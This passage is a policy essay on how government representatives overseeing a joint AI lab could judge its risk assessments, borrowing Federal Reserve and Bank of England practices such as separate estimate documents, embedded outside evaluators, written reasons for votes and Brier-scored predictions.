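OpenAI has had a more public dispute over its safety work. David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports, had left by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. One departure can't show who is right, and neither statement shows whether anyone changed an assessment under pressure. A lab's board would want to hear from the person in that job before they leave.

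A lab's incentives don't all favour reassuring assessments. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and its alignment work. A company that wants a reputation for caution may also gain from announcing a risk. A joint lab would avoid the bias that comes from having private shareholders, but its owners might fear that a rival country would get ahead, and its scientists would still want to run their experiment.

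Putting the assessors in a government department would not guarantee their independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes how officials at the US government's centre for AI standards, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office.

### Whether anyone publishes and scores old assessments

AI companies publish their risk assessments sooner than the Federal Reserve publishes its staff forecasts. Anthropic published its 186-page August report, which covered February to July, within weeks of the end of July. The Fed's staff forecasts from the same months will stay secret until about the end of 2031.

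But nobody has turned this material into a record of accuracy, and changing definitions would make that difficult. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the new definitions are more specific than the old ones. The change should make future assessments easier to check but makes them harder to compare with earlier ones, much as happened when economists switched between measures of inflation. Mowshowitz also complains that the company several times conceded versions of his objections without changing its conclusions. Anthropic's report includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment, but Claude is not an independent source on its own risks.

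Outside reviews are the closest thing an AI lab has to a forecast score, and their terms improved during 2026. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic could veto publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, relied entirely on the company's own report and was subject to the same veto. Anthropic redacted nothing from either review. By November, it could only redact confidential information, and METR could disclose that it had done so. Practice is still uneven, though. For the launch of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests that Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

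A common assessment of several labs would be more informative, just as Bernanke learned more by comparing six central banks than he could have from one. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI made a start by taking part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). This may not be enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI still depend on tests that the companies run themselves or on assessors they choose, and proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. An auditor can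 check whether a lab followed its own procedures, but can assess the lab's judgment only if the lab has made predictions specific enough to be proved wrong.

### How far the comparison holds

The best argument for learning from central banks is that they have spent decades on the same problem of how people should use expert work they cannot redo. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a lab that knows much more than the representatives will have real authority (effective control over decisions) over training runs, whatever its founding treaty provides.

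The division of labour that Svensson and the Romers recommended also exposes a problem with calling a risk "low". Suppose a representative would accept a chance of catastrophe of at most 1 in 1,000. The representative should approve the run if the lab's assessors mean 1 in 10,000 by "low", and refuse it if they mean 1 in 100. The word combines an estimate of the danger with a judgment about how much danger is acceptable. The governments should make that judgment, but the lab makes it for them whenever it reports a category instead of a number.

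The main reason for deferring to central bank staff does not carry over to an AI lab. The Romers showed that policymakers who departed from the staff's inflation forecast usually made it worse. Nobody can show that overriding a lab's risk assessments makes them worse, and the lab's assessors have more to gain from a particular answer than central bank staff do. Any track record the lab built up would also go out of date quickly, because a lab may replace its models several times a year, while an economy changes slowly enough for forecasts from ten years ago to be of some use.

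Mistakes at an AI lab can also be harder to reverse. A committee that raises interest rates too far can lower them at the next meeting, though some people will have lost their jobs. No later vote can undo the theft of a dangerous model or a disaster caused by its use. Certainty equivalence, the result that lets a rate-setting committee work from average forecasts, does not hold here. Almost any training run will most likely end without anything terrible happening, but the representatives need to know about the unlikely outcomes.

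These objections rule out simply deferring to experts. They are weaker as objections to borrowing the practices that let a committee find out whether its experts deserve trust, and they make some of those practices more urgent.

### An estimate separate from the recommendation

The Federal Reserve's staff put their forecast in Tealbook A and the policy options in Tealbook B. A joint lab could go further by having different people write each document. Its risk assessors would send their estimates to the governments' representatives before management saw them, and management would then add its recommendation in a separate document. The lab would record any later change to the estimates and the reason for it. If Anthropic's survey had worked this way, the representatives would have seen that five of the 16 employees first gave a less reassuring answer, and they would have seen the company's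 reasons for discounting those answers.

The assessors should give probabilities and ranges for defined events under more than one option, such as starting the training run immediately, delaying it for two months to improve security, or training a smaller model first. A committee that sees a single proposal, as the FOMC did in June 2026, can only accept it or object. Anthropic's two-month delay shows that waiting is a realistic choice.

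The lab should also state the conditioning assumption behind each estimate. It may judge a model safe on the assumption that its classifiers will work, and the eleven-month gap shows that this assumption can be wrong without anyone noticing. The representatives should therefore see one estimate that assumes the safeguards work as planned and another that assumes they fail.

### Advisers who work for the representatives

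The Bank of England's external members have their own analysts, and each Reserve Bank president has a research department. Government representatives would need such help more than either, since they might not know which questions to ask.

AI companies have begun to admit outside evaluators, though none from governments. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It wants evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. According to Stanton, Amodei would also require a risk assessment whenever a company begins to train a frontier model, and let the government block runs that pose an unacceptable risk.

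Amodei has compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. He argues that METR has too few people for the job, that its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR had disclosed the social ties itself, and its November findings were somewhat uncomfortable for Anthropic, which suggests that METR is more useful than Gyges allows. But he is right that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

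A joint lab could fix that problem more easily than a private company can. The governments that own it could employ the advisers themselves and write the right of access into the founding agreement, so that management could not remove them. Finding advisers whose errors differ from the lab's would be harder, because outsiders who share the staff's data and training can make the same mistakes. METR, for example, based its September view of Mythos 5.2 partly on a questionnaire and an interview with the company's own researchers. Some advisers should therefore come from other fields, such as biosecurity or computer crime, and run tests the lab did not design.

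### Written reasons for departing from the estimate

Members of the Bank of England's committee now publish short statements under their own names, and Huw Pill has argued that they should be able to explain any departure from the framework that links data to policy. The lab's owners could apply the same rule. They would first agree on the largest risk they would accept, much as Svensson wanted the committee to announce its loss function. A representative who voted to approve a run whose estimated risk was above that limit, or to block one whose estimated risk was below it, would have to explain why in writing.

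The reasons would show whether the representative doubted the estimate or wanted a different limit. Advisers can investigate a claim like "I think the assessors are too optimistic about theft", but testing can't settle a political position like "My government will not accept this level of risk". Published votes at central banks often mix the two.

Amodei wants any government decision to block a model to follow a defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary and secretive judgments. Written reasons would serve that purpose too, but representatives who know that departing from the estimate means extra work and public criticism may find it easier to go along with the lab. The rule should therefore also require a brief reason from anyone who votes with the estimate.

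### Predictions that someone scores

The Bank of England's evaluation report compares the Bank's old forecasts with what happened. To do the same for a lab, the representatives would need a list of events that could occur within months of a training run. For example, the new model might exceed a stated score on a particular test, outside testers might defeat a safeguard within 30 days, or the lab might have to report a defined type of security incident. Before each run, the lab's assessors and an outside panel would each give a probability for every event. The representatives' advisers should choose the events, because the lab could choose easy ones.

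The usual way to score such predictions is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better.

Suppose the list contains ten events and three of them happen. The lab had given each event a 10 percent probability, and the outside panel had given each 30 percent.

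lab: (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.25

panel: (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21

The panel did better. The lab's score is the same as it would have got by saying 50 percent every time. When a forecaster gives every event the same probability, p, and a share f of them happen, the score can also be written as:

score = (p − f)² + f × (1 − f)

The first term is the penalty for being too confident or too worried on average. It is 0.04 for the lab and zero for the panel. The second term is 0.21 for both, and a forecaster could reduce it only by telling the likely events from the unlikely ones.

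We can't conclude much from this. The table shows how the scores depend on the number of events that happen, and how likely each number is under each forecaster's probability.

| Events that happen | Lab's score | Panel's score | Chance if 10% is right | Chance if 30% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 35% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 39% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 6% | 27% |
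| 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1% | 20% |

The lab and the panel would have tied with one fewer event, and the lab would have won with two fewer. Even if the panel's 30 percent is exactly right, the lab has about a 15 percent chance of the better score and a 23 percent chance of a tie. Three events are about 4.6 times as likely if the panel is right as if the lab is right. If the representatives thought the two equally credible beforehand, they should now put the probability that the panel is right at about 82 percent.

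That calculation also treats the ten events as unrelated. If a single weakness in the model's training caused all three, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, as with overlapping inflation forecasts. The representatives would need several years of predictions, from many training runs and preferably from several labs, before they could learn much from the scores about whom to believe.

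Scores may never help with the largest risks. Suppose the lab puts the chance that a training run leads to a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, while the panel puts it at 1 in 100. After ten runs without a catastrophe, the lab has the better Brier score. But if the panel is right, ten safe runs would still happen about 90 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one catastrophe would require about 300 runs. No government should be willing to accept that risk to collect the data.

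A lab's score on smaller events is only indirect evidence of how well it can estimate a danger that no one has ever seen. In the 1990s, the Federal Reserve's staff were still clearly better than outsiders at judging current inflation, but D'Agostino and Whelan could no longer detect an advantage in forecasting it a year ahead. Similarly, a lab's assessors might predict test results very well and still misjudge what a determined criminal could do with the model. A poor score is more informative than a good one, because if a lab is repeatedly surprised by what its own models can do in routine tests, its owners have good reason to doubt its estimates of unseen dangers.
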